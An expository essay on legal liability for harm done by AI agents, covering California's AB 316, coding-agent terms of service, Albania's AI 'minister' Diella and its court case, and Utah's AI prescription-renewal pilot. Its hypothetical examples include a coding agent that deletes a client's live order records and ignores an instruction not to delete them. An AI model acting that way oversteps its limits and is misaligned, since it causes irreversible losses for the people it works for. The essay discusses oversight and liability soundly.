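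Under clause (b), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) gives a wrong diagnosis and a defamatory text as examples of possible harms. The bill originally covered only those who developed or used AI, but the California Legislature added those who modify it. Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, a law firm's guide for businesses, concludes that the clause now covers the whole supply chain, from the company that trains a model to the business that uses it. An operator cannot use the defence even if it could know little about how the model works.

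Clause (c) lists what defendants may still argue:

- They may raise any other affirmative defence, and present evidence about causation or foreseeability. (An affirmative defence is a reason to clear a defendant even if the plaintiff's allegations are true, for example that the plaintiff sued too late.)
- They may present evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity", which courts use to divide damages among those at fault.

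Under the second of these permissions, a developer can still argue that the human supervisor should have caught the error, for example because the operator's staff ought to have read the agent's log. If the court divides the damages by fault, this argument could reduce the amount the developer owes, as with Goodin's yachtsmen. Clause (b) presumably stops the developer from blaming the software for part of the harm, but it doesn't stop the developer from blaming the operator's staff.

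### A defence that nobody had won with

Nobody involved in AB 316 seems to have known of a defendant who escaped liability by blaming an autonomous AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee found no successful example and cited only Air Canada's attempt. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "a theoretical defense" that would probably fail. Supporters wanted to rule out the defense before companies could spend years testing it in court. One of the bill's sponsors, the Children's Advocacy Institute, complained that courts had taken 25 years to decide that ordinary product liability law applies to Amazon's marketplace.

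Opponents mainly worried that the ban would reach too far. TechNet, a technology industry group, argued that it risked creating strict liability, or liability without fault. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce later made a narrower objection. They understood why the state wanted to stop companies from blaming an AI, but feared that judges would exclude any evidence about what the AI did, even if it was relevant to causation, foreseeability or someone else's fault. The Senate committee replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims, and that defendants could still present evidence to rebut those claims.

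According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), the Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available. The amendment, now clause (c), gave the opponents most of what they had asked for. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) shows that the Assembly approved the amended bill by 78 votes to 0.

The amendment may also have weakened the ban. The Assembly committee had quoted an earlier analysis predicting that defendants would argue that an AI had acted unforeseeably, "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". Yet clause (c) expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. A company may not argue that its agent acted on its own, but it may argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, and both arguments could describe the same event.

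The difference still matters, because the second argument is about what the company knew or could have found out by testing. Much also depends on how narrowly a court describes the mistake. Anyone could predict that a mail agent would sometimes pick the wrong recipient, but hardly anyone that it would send a particular manuscript to a particular rival. If courts ask only about the general kind of error, most operators will struggle with this defence, since they use agents to make choices that nobody has programmed. No reported ruling seems to have applied section 1714.46 yet, although a trial judge could have done so unnoticed.

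### How a careful operator can still win

Suppose a property company lets an AI agent run the sprinklers around its flats. One night the agent floods the workshop of a violin maker next door and ruins $30,000 worth of instruments. The company had run the agent alongside the previous timer for three months, limited each valve opening to 20 minutes, and read the logs every week. The agent keeps to the limit that night but opens the same valve eleven times in a row, which it has never done before.

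The violin maker sues for negligence. She has to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused her loss. AB 316 prevents the company from arguing that the agent acted autonomously, but this makes little difference because the company doesn't need that argument. It produces the test results, the limit and the logs, and argues that it took reasonable care. If the jury agrees, the company has not breached its duty and the violin maker bears the whole loss. With or without AB 316, she would have a much better case if the company had stopped reading the logs in spring and they showed the agent reopening valves ever since.

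The violin maker might have been better off if a human had flooded her workshop. If a gardener employed by the company had carelessly left the valve open, the company would normally be vicariously liable, even if it had taken care itself. AB 316 does not extend vicarious liability to AI agents. The Assembly committee wondered whether the owners of a rogue AI would one day claim that it had acted outside the scope of its duties, as employers sometimes do about employees. Until courts or legislators decide how far to treat AI agents like employees, a company that replaces its gardener with software may reduce what it owes the neighbours. The violin maker could instead sue the developer under product liability law, which does not always require fault, but she would first have to persuade the court that the agent is a product.

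Baker Botts advises companies to keep test results, monitoring logs and evidence of human oversight, because the remaining defences depend on them. This gives companies a reason to perform their residual duties, or at least to produce records suggesting that they did.

California has also considered rewarding careful selection directly. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version of another bill, which would have given immunity from civil claims for harm caused by an AI that an approved private body had certified. By June 2025, the bill offered only a presumption against liability that a plaintiff could rebut. Governor Newsom signed the final version in September 2026. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a voluntary audit can now "help mitigate legal liability".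 The original immunity would have resembled the careful trustee's release from liability, but it would apparently have left victims with no one else to sue.

### Coding agents and the small print

An operator that has to pay a victim may want to recover the money from the company that supplied the agent. Whether it can do so depends largely on their contract, which is often a set of standard terms the operator accepted when it opened an account.

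*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examines the terms of nine AI coding tools from suppliers including OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Google. Two researchers independently read 14 documents, most of them terms of service, as they stood in February 2026. They classified the clauses by four topics: who owns the output, who is responsible for it, what the supplier may do with the data, and whether the wording anticipates automated or delegated use. They discussed ambiguous clauses until they agreed.

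All nine suppliers left responsibility for the output with the user, and most also granted the user the rights to it. OpenAI requires users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. GitHub makes users responsible for ensuring that Copilot's suggestions do not break the law or infringe anyone's rights. Anthropic's terms cover text and also "Actions", which include manipulating software and which users accept at their own risk. Treude concludes that suppliers treat "delegation" as "use", so that whatever an agent does counts as an extension of what its user intended, however much the agent decided for itself.

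The suppliers differ more in how they handle losses. Anthropic caps its total liability at $100 or what the user paid, whichever is greater. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains require users to indemnify them, or cover their losses, for certain claims. OpenAI offers business customers some protection, but withdraws it if they disabled or ignored relevant safety features.

Treude calls these findings preliminary. The study covers only nine tools, and several of the documents date from 2023 or 2024, when coding tools did much less on their own. It also doesn't test whether courts would enforce what suppliers wrote. Still, the pattern is consistent enough to matter to anyone who uses a coding agent under standard terms.

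Suppose a freelance programmer asks an agent to speed up a client's online shop, and the agent deletes the order records, losing the client $50,000. If the programmer has to pay, a liability cap like Anthropic's would let her recover very little from the supplier. The client never agreed to the supplier's terms, so those terms alone don't stop the client from suing the supplier directly. But if they include an indemnity that covers such a claim, the programmer could have to reimburse the supplier.

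### Can the user do what the terms require?

The suppliers have a reasonable case. The programmer chose to use an agent, knew that the order records mattered, and decided what the agent could reach. The supplier knew none of this, and could hardly insure every customer's business for the price of a subscription. Treating the agent as the programmer's tool is also consistent with Goodin's view that delegating a task does not end a person's responsibility for the result. Rivers reasoned similarly when he treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website.

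But the programmer has much less control over the agent than an airline has over its own website. She can meet part of the selection duty by testing the agent on a copy of the shop and denying it access to the live records. She cannot inspect how the supplier trained it, and she will see far fewer of its failures than the supplier, which can collect reports from all its customers. If the supplier updates the model, her earlier tests may no longer be a good guide to how it behaves.

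The terms assume that users can validate what they receive, but Treude points out that this gets harder as tools do more of the work. A suggested line of code is easy to check, but an agent may change forty files and run commands along the way. A programmer who does not check all of it has not met her obligations under the terms. Many users may not know about these obligations, since suppliers rarely mention them in the product itself.

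To correct a mistake, she can stop the agent, restore a backup if she has one, apologise to the client and repay some of the loss. Only the supplier can correct a fault in the model. A liability cap weakens its financial reason to do so, although the supplier still has a reputation to protect.

So the terms leave the programmer with some duties she can perform well and others she can perform only with the supplier's help. Treude proposes that tools record the instructions, the agent's actions and the model version behind each change, so users can trace an error to its source. He also suggests assigning responsibility separately for starting a task, approving the plan, carrying it out and putting the result into use. The programmer could then fairly be held responsible for giving the agent access to live records, and the supplier for an agent that ignored an instruction not to delete them.

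Without a division like this, the standard terms could help suppliers in court. AB 316 allows a developer to present evidence that someone else was at fault, and the developer could point to a user who accepted a duty to review all output. A court might give that argument less weight if the supplier had advertised the agent as able to work unsupervised. Under Goodin's first requirement, a supplier that relies on users to catch errors needs good reason to believe that they will.

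## Albania's AI minister

On 11 September 2025, Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama introduced an AI chatbot called Diella ("sun" in Albanian) as a cabinet minister that would take over public procurement, the buying of goods and services with public money. The decrees that followed made Rama himself responsible for Diella.

### The announcement and the decrees

Diella began in January 2025 as the virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's website for public services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), a state body, developed it. According to MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025), its new job was to manage and award all public contracts, which Rama said would make the process "100% free of corruption". Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports his claim that Diella would be immune to bribes,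 intimidation and favouritism. Ministries would hand over their tenders step by step. Firstpost noted that the government had not disclosed how far humans would oversee the system.

President Bajram Begaj then signed two decrees. Decree 331, of 12 September, appointed Rama prime minister and made him responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister" of artificial intelligence. Decree 333, of 15 September, appointed the Council of Ministers, Albania's cabinet, and repeated that responsibility. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) points out that Diella was not listed separately among the cabinet's 16 members. Diella's title on the cabinet's website is still Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence.

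Parliament met on 18 September to discuss the new government's programme. Rama gave Diella the floor, and an avatar in traditional dress appeared on the screens and said in a speech, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition deputies banged on their tables. Fortune (2025) reports that the programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber and that the session ended after 25 minutes. The deputies had lost an early chance to ask who would check the system's work.

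### What Diella has done in procurement

There is no public evidence that Diella has awarded any tenders. In October 2025, DW found no sign that it played a real part in decisions, and an IT specialist, Besmir Semanaj, called it "just a chatbot". In March 2026, Rama said Albania should finish bringing AI into procurement by 2027, according to NOA's *Rama* (2026).

In May 2026, Rama denied that Diella had become inactive. Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike* quotes him as saying that local experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications for an electronic procurement system with AI, that the World Bank had cleared them without objections, and that construction was about to begin. In November, he announced that work on the system was beginning. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* describes AI that will analyse risks and prepare documents, while Diella keeps a virtual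 file on each business so that bidders no longer have to gather paperwork. These tasks are useful but fall far short of choosing the winning bidder.

Most of Diella's work is still answering citizens on e-Albania. According to a video message in the avatar's voice, reported in 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, Diella had handled more than 3 million interactions since January 2025 and helped issue over 160,000 documents. These are the government's own figures, and they measure use, not accuracy. The message described the transformation of procurement as a future task.

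In procurement, Diella so far has only a title. It can hardly breach a role duty there until somebody gives it the work.

### Why the court rejected the challenge

Thirty-nine deputies of the main opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the passages about the virtual minister. They argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure, had given the prime minister a responsibility found in neither the constitution nor any statute, and had broken the rules for appointing ministers. NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025) reports their view that only parliament could create a body of ministerial rank, however innovative the project.

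The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. As Radio Nacional (2026) summarises them, the court took the complaints in three parts:

1. The deputies had asked for abstract review, in which the court compares a general rule with the constitution. But the decrees addressed one person, the newly appointed prime minister, and did not in themselves create new powers or structures. The court therefore could not review them in this way.
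2. The complaint that the president had intruded on the powers of the prime minister, cabinet and parliament might amount to a dispute between institutions. To bring one, the deputies had to show that he had infringed a constitutional power of their own, and they had not identified any.
3. The decrees had not appointed Diella to the cabinet or to any constitutional office, so the rules on who may become a minister did not apply.

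The court therefore did not decide whether the arrangement was constitutional, as the Bosnian broadcaster ATV made clear in its report on the October decision. But the government can carry on as before because the decrees remain in force, as Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale “Diella”* (2026) confirms.

Diella's title was hard to challenge partly because it had so little legal effect. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), they would have examined the merits because, in their view, a minister has to be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also thought that presenting Diella as a minister conflicted with the law on how the cabinet and administration work, so it was not just a political choice or a matter of image.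 *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that they wanted to strike the provisions down.

The dissenters have a point, because a title can affect whom people blame even if it gives its holder no power. The majority's best answer is probably that courts review legal acts, and that voters and parliament have to deal with misleading publicity.

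### A tool cannot transfer a public power

The majority also commented on AI in public administration more generally. It said that the constitution and statutes give powers to particular public bodies and officials, and that using a technological tool cannot create, widen, transfer or replace those powers. It added that whoever holds a power remains accountable for anything they do with AI and cannot use the technology as an excuse.

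The court also said that public bodies need a clear legal basis for using AI, especially where its results may affect people's rights. They must provide human oversight, protect personal data and guard against cyberattacks and discrimination. They also need a way to suspend the system if someone may have manipulated or compromised its data.

The principle is close to Goodin's view of delegation, but the court gives Diella less than Goodin gives a delegate, who at least acquires the task. The court described Diella as a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, so it acquires no public power. If Diella ranks five bids for a bridge, the ranking is only information until a competent official adopts it. An award that no official had adopted would presumably be invalid.

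This makes clear who must answer for an award, but it doesn't guarantee that a human actually made the decision. An official who approves whichever firm the system ranks first, without looking at the bids, has still formally exercised the power. The court's requirement of human oversight is meant to prevent this, and how well it works will depend on how much checking the law requires.

### How far the remarks bind

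The court's finding that Diella is not a minister is part of the reasons for its decision, because it answered one of the complaints. The court also said that there must be human oversight and a way to suspend the system, though it did not order anyone to create one. These requirements are not part of the reasons, because the request would have failed without them. Lawyers call such passages *obiter dicta*, or things said in passing, and usually treat them as guidance rather than binding rules.

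Officials would still be unwise to ignore the guidance, because the same court may hear the next case. Unlike the deputies, a company that lost a tender after an AI system misjudged its bid would have a concrete dispute, and it could cite the guidance.

Another judge agreed with the result but thought the majority had said too much. He thought it was enough that the decrees were not general rules, and that the court should not have addressed complaints the deputies had not brought in that form. He warned that the extra reasoning could make it harder for others to bring cases to the court, because of *res judicata*, the principle that courts do not reopen what they have already decided. If he is right, those cases may include the ones in which the majority's guidance would matter.

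### Can a prime minister supervise tenders?

The decrees made Rama responsible for "setting up and running" the virtual minister, a responsibility that largely overlaps with the three residual duties. He can perform some of them in person. He can select a fit system by having experts test it on old tenders whose flaws they already know, and by deciding which contracts it may handle. The World Bank's clearance counts in his favour on selection, though it covers a plan rather than a working system. He can also order officials to suspend the system if it fails.

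Supervision is harder, because no prime minister can read every ranking. Like the German estate owner, Rama would need an organisation that finds errors. Appointing one official to watch the AI minister might not be enough, since a person can struggle to supervise even one machine, as safety drivers in self-driving cars have found.

Rama's political interests make this harder. He has promised tenders entirely free of corruption, so any error his staff reported would embarrass him. Many of the contracts would also be his own government's. It would be safer for someone outside the government to check the results and publish the findings.

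Rama would also not be solely responsible. In May 2026, he said that ministries no longer run tenders and a central purchasing operator now handles them, with agencies and local authorities also involved. Under the court's principle, whichever of these has the legal power to award a contract is accountable for the award. The decrees make Rama responsible for the system that advises that body.

Suppose the system misreads a safety certificate and excludes the lowest bidder for a €10 million bridge, and the next-lowest bid is €1 million higher. The purchasing body says that it relied on the prime minister's system, and Rama says that the purchasing body made the award. Like Goodin's parents and godparents, neither can escape responsibility by pointing to the other, but their shared responsibility doesn't ensure that anyone reads the certificate. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether the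 purchasing body must check every exclusion itself, or only those that the system marks as doubtful.

### What the agency owes

Only the developer of the new procurement system, whether AKSHI or a contractor, can do some of the work. It has to test the software, control who can change the scoring rules, record which version produced each ranking, and build the means of suspension that the court wants. Without this, Rama and the purchasing bodies could not perform their own duties. DW reported in October 2025 that the government had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision, and Semanaj complained that outsiders did not know who was responsible for maintaining it.

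AKSHI's own tenders have since led to a criminal case. Radio Nacional's *Mirlinda Karcanaj del pas dy orësh nga SPAK* reports that its director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, was under house arrest by March 2026. Her deputy, Hava Delibashi, left house arrest on 24 March. SPAK, Albania's special prosecutor's office against corruption and organised crime, accuses both of violating the equality of bidders in tenders as part of a structured criminal group. Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* says SPAK has seized assets worth €40 million from Karçanaj and four other people.

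By November, Karçanaj was no longer director, and a court required her to report to the prosecutors. Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears before SPAK* still described the case as an investigation. The accusations concern the agency's contracts rather than the design of Diella.

Once prosecutors had accused AKSHI's two most senior officials of rigging tenders, Rama had a strong reason to have outsiders inspect anything the agency built for awarding tenders. He may not have foreseen the charges when he chose AKSHI in September 2025, so it would be unfair to judge that choice by them. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI* reports that Rama defended the agency by saying that digital services had ended the queues at public offices. That may be true, but bidders can't judge from it whether to trust the agency with tenders.

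### Bribes and rigged criteria

The government's case for automation starts from a real corruption problem. *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026) cites figures showing that Albania has prosecuted 30 former high officials in corruption cases and convicted 10 officials. Software cannot be bribed or intimidated. If it scores every bid by the same published rules, officials have fewer chances to sell favours, and a good log would make tampering easier to find. The opposition accused the government of planning to hide corruption behind Diella but, Fortune noted, had not explained how this would work.

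The AKSHI case suggests how corruption could survive automated scoring. According to SPAK, officials favoured certain companies by setting unlawful criteria for the tenders, and two businessmen intimidated rival bidders into withdrawing their appeals. Neither method depends on bribing the person who scores the bids. A program that applied the rigged criteria correctly would still choose the favoured company, and the losers would find it harder to complain because the program cannot take bribes. Automation could therefore remove one opportunity for corruption without coming close to Rama's 100 per cent.

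Critics fear that the title will hide the people who still make these choices. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports a worry in the region that political avatars will become scapegoats, and quotes an observer's joke: "When unpopular decisions come, blame the bot." The court rejected that liability shield for public bodies in its remarks, but a citizen who hears that "Minister Diella" chose the winner may never ask which official wrote the criteria. The government could easily answer much of this criticism by publicly naming, for every award that Diella influences, the people who set the criteria and approved the winner.

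## Utah's automated prescription renewals

Since January 2026, an AI system in Utah has been deciding whether to renew prescriptions for patients with long-term conditions. In the pilot's first phase, a human doctor still approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. Most of the dispute is about the later phases, when doctors would review renewals afterwards, and then only a few of them.

### What the AI may renew

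Doctronic, the startup behind the system, runs an AI health assistant and sells video appointments with doctors. It needed the state's help because Utah reserves prescribing for licensed practitioners. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can temporarily suspend rules so that companies can test AI products. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although it is titled a draft, the office, Doctronic and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed it in October 2025.

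A patient proves her identity online and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the photo against prescription records in the Surescripts network, then asks about her condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies, and recent illnesses and tests. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, it can renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. These checks are the AI's role duty. Each renewal costs the patient $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

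The agreement lists 192 drugs, including blood pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances, and after a limited number of renewals the patient has to see a clinician. It must pass a case to a doctor if:

- the case falls outside the guidelines or is clinically complex;
- the information conflicts, for example because Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose;
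- the patient's condition suggests that the drug may be causing complications;
- the patient or the pharmacist asks for a doctor.

### The rules Utah relaxed

The Division of Professional Licensing disciplines doctors and pursues people who practise without a licence. It promised not to enforce the rules on unlicensed practice against the AI's renewals, as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement. It also relaxed some telehealth rules, so the AI does not have to give patients a medical record.

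A third promise protects the doctor named as prescriber on each renewal, who works for Doctronic or under contract to it. The division will not discipline that doctor for relying on the AI if he only served as the named prescriber and did not deal directly with the patient or another provider. This is the reverse of Rule 11, which a lawyer breaks by signing a filing he has not read.

The promises bind only the division, and Doctronic must still obey federal law. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

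### How the doctors' review thins out

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision | Before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision | Afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month | Afterwards |

Reports disagree about the first row. Becker's Hospital Review, following Politico, wrote that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions "in each medication class". The agreement counts the first 250 patients across the whole system. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, by the Stanford health law professor Mello (2026), does the same. The drug list has nine classes, so reviewing 250 prescriptions in each would have required 2,250 reviews. With 250 patients spread over 192 drugs, a rarely used drug could reach Phase Two before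 any doctor has reviewed a renewal of it.

Accounts of Phase Two also conflict. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10 per cent sample, whereas the agreement requires doctors to review every decision. The office's director can amend the plan in writing. If he has done so, sampling would begin after 250 patients instead of 1,250.

The state says Doctronic must show consistent safety before moving to the next phase. The agreement lists what to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum scores, so the office has to judge what rate is high enough.

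In Phase One, the AI advises and a doctor decides. In Phase Two, the AI decides and a doctor can correct the decision, possibly after the patient has taken the medication. In Phase Three, doctors don't review most renewals unless the AI refers the case to them or the patient or pharmacist asks for a review. Patients then depend heavily on the AI to recognise the cases it should not handle. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected that human review in such designs becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

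### What a sample of one in ten can catch

Suppose that in one month of Phase Three the system issues 1,000 renewals, of which 20 (2 per cent) are wrong. Doctors review 100 of them, picked at random. Each has a 98 per cent chance of being right, so the chance that all 100 are right is about 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13 per cent. The doctors therefore have about an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one error, but on average they will find only two of the 20. Nobody reviews the other 18 cases, so those patients keep taking a drug that a doctor would have stopped or questioned.

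At 5 per cent, the lowest rate in the agreement, the chance of finding any error falls to about 64 per cent, and about 19 wrong renewals go unreviewed. The chance would also fall, to about 18 per cent, if the system issued only 100 renewals a month and doctors reviewed ten of them.

Sampling is a reasonable way to supervise the process, and it fits Goodin's requirement to check from time to time that a process is working as expected. It would probably reveal a 2 per cent error rate after a few months. But it does not protect every patient, and even the two whose errors the doctors find benefit only if someone reaches them in time.

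Doctors could protect patients better with the same effort by reviewing every renewal of a blood thinner and very few of vitamin D. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed a similar approach in a May memo. Before each renewal of three drugs that affect clotting, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures, and pass the case to a doctor if the patient answered yes to any question. These patients would also see a doctor after about 90 days and then twice a year. The office wanted to remove flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list.

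### How careful is the ordinary check?

The loss of a doctor's review matters less if that review was never very thorough. The memo notes that in ordinary practices a covering clinician often approves refills from a queue, giving little attention to each patient's recent tests. Utah's pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill, in some cases for 30 days, without the prescriber's authorisation. Refusing a renewal can also do harm. The memo cites an estimate that about 125,000 American deaths a year are associated with patients not taking their medicines as prescribed.

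The memo acknowledges that these comparisons have limits. A pharmacist talks to the patient and may have known her for years. A full health record is also most useful in long-term illness, and Surescripts cannot show that a patient's kidneys have got worse since her last prescription.

The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain a patient's health record or hold a free video appointment before any renewal. It rejected this partly because about 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and they may gain the most from the service. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share a health record or attend a video appointment, and that it note the reasons of those who decline.

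One of its arguments for this softer rule looks weak. The memo says the drug list already leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it later calls for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure pill on the list, and for current laboratory results before the AI renews the drugs that affect clotting.

### The first five months

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study, which examined treatment of new complaints rather than prescription renewals. Mello considered the pre-launch evidence limited.

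The state published figures on renewals in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report them as percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

- The AI recommended renewal in 720 cases (72 per cent). The reviewing doctors agreed in 655 of these (91 per cent) and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in the other 65.
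- The AI escalated 280 cases (28 per cent) to a doctor. The doctors thought this was warranted in 193 of them (69 per cent) and overly cautious in 87.

A second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information. At least one of the two was satisfied with 97 per cent of the 720 recommended renewals, leaving about 22 that satisfied neither. Because the second doctor reviewed only the disagreements, the second opinion could only raise the AI's score. A second doctor might also have questioned some of the 655 renewals that the first had approved.

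The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, so they may have had a reason to be lenient. They also judged each renewal by the information the AI had gathered, which makes it hard to notice something the patient was never asked about. The American College of Physicians argued that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently.

According to the State of Utah's slides, *Healthcare AI*, state officials told the licensing board that the reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. This is a good result for the AI, but it also suggests that one doctor's agreement is an unreliable test of whether a renewal was right.

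About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in the disagreements as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

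A clean record in such a small pilot is weak evidence against rare harms. If the system seriously harmed one patient in 500, there would still be about a 61 per cent chance of seeing no serious harm among the first 250 patients.

The high rate of unnecessary escalation is reassuring for now. Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would spare some patients a delay, but the AI could then approve some of the cases that doctors thought it was right to escalate. The office has said it is in no hurry to make the system less cautious.

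### The licensing board's call to stop

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state and strongly recommended suspending the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions, and that, without one, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

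The state refused the next day. In its reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the board's role was advisory. It also suggested that the board should have made its recommendation in a public meeting. Its main reason for continuing the pilot was that a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal.

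This is a good answer about Phase One, but it does not address the objection to Phases Two and Three, which remove that safeguard by design. The state did promise to show the board the data as it came in, and it kept the power to change or cancel the pilot.

The state has since partly responded to its critics. In March there were no plans for an independent evaluation, according to Mello. The office has now started one, set up a joint working group with the board, and put Mello on an advisory group. The state's slides also list stronger requirements on health records and the removal of one drug, presumably flecainide.

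Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in Phase One after seven months. The agreement ran for 12 months from 24 October 2025, and the state could extend it once, by up to 12 months. Without an extension, Doctronic lost its protection in late October 2026, before the AI had any established record of renewing prescriptions without a doctor's approval.

### Who answers for a wrong renewal?

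Alan Smith, the board's chair, has asked who would be liable if a refill caused problems, according to Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026). Suppose that in Phase Three the AI renews a woman's apixaban, a blood thinner, for 90 days. Ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely, and she has started taking it every day for a bad knee. The AI fails to ask about it, and a month later she is in hospital with a serious bleed.

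**Doctronic** is the obvious one to pay, because it built the system, runs it and earns the fee. The agreement makes it "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system. It also preserves injured people's existing legal remedies, but that clause creates no new ones. The woman still has to persuade a court that a software company can owe her a doctor's duty of care, or find some other ground for her claim. According to TechTarget, Mello found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries.

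Doctronic's terms of service made this worse. In them, the company said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memo, the office told Doctronic to delete the first two provisions for renewals and lift the cap for claims arising from the pilot. According to the state's slides, Doctronic has updated its terms to clarify liability. The users of Treude's coding agents had no such help. A regulator that can cancel a pilot at any time has much more power to negotiate standard terms than a patient paying $4.

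**The company's doctors** are easier to hold responsible in Phase One, when one of them has reviewed and approved the renewal. In Phase Three, the named prescriber may know nothing about the woman. She can still sue him, because the licensing division's promise covers only its own enforcement. But she would have to show what he did wrong, and her best argument may be that he let a process use his name without finding out whether it worked.

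**The original prescriber** probably owes nothing for the renewal. He did not delegate the task or choose the AI, and he cannot stop the renewal. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that individual doctors cannot opt out because the state regards that choice as the patient's. He is still responsible for his own prescription, including any warning he should have given about ibuprofen. He may also have limited the refills so that the patient would come back for a check-up, and it would be unfair to blame him if she missed it because the AI renewed her prescription.

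**The state** lifted the prohibition, approved the company's plan, and decides when doctors may stop approving each renewal, so it has something close to all three residual duties, even though it never renewed prescriptions itself and is not a delegator in the ordinary sense. Under the agreement, Doctronic must cover any claims against the office and the division that arise from the company's work. This does not cost the woman anything if Doctronic can pay, but it gives the state less financial reason to be careful about starting Phase Three.

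### What the malpractice policy settles

Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review. If the woman wins, the insurance makes her more likely to be paid, even if the startup has little money of its own. Because the insurer may have to pay for the AI's mistakes, it also has a reason to ask how often they happen.

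Doctronic's malpractice policy does not determine whether anyone is liable. Such insurance normally pays when the insured person or company is legally liable or settles a claim. It does not make the AI a defendant, and Doctronic's agreement with its insurer does not oblige a court to judge the AI as it would a doctor. The protection the policy offers also depends on whom it covers, how much it pays and what it excludes.

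Doctronic's old terms of service show that an insurance policy alone can be worth little to an injured patient. If a court had enforced them, the woman's claim would have failed or been worth about $200, so the insurer would have paid almost nothing. The company could have truthfully advertised a physician's standard of accountability even though its patients had signed most of that accountability away. The office's demand to change the terms may therefore do more for an injured patient than the insurance.

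Even with good terms, a physician's standard does not cover every bad outcome. If the AI had asked about ibuprofen and the woman had forgotten to mention it, a careful doctor might have renewed the drug too. She would then probably have no malpractice claim, but compensation funds for AI agents could cover cases like hers.

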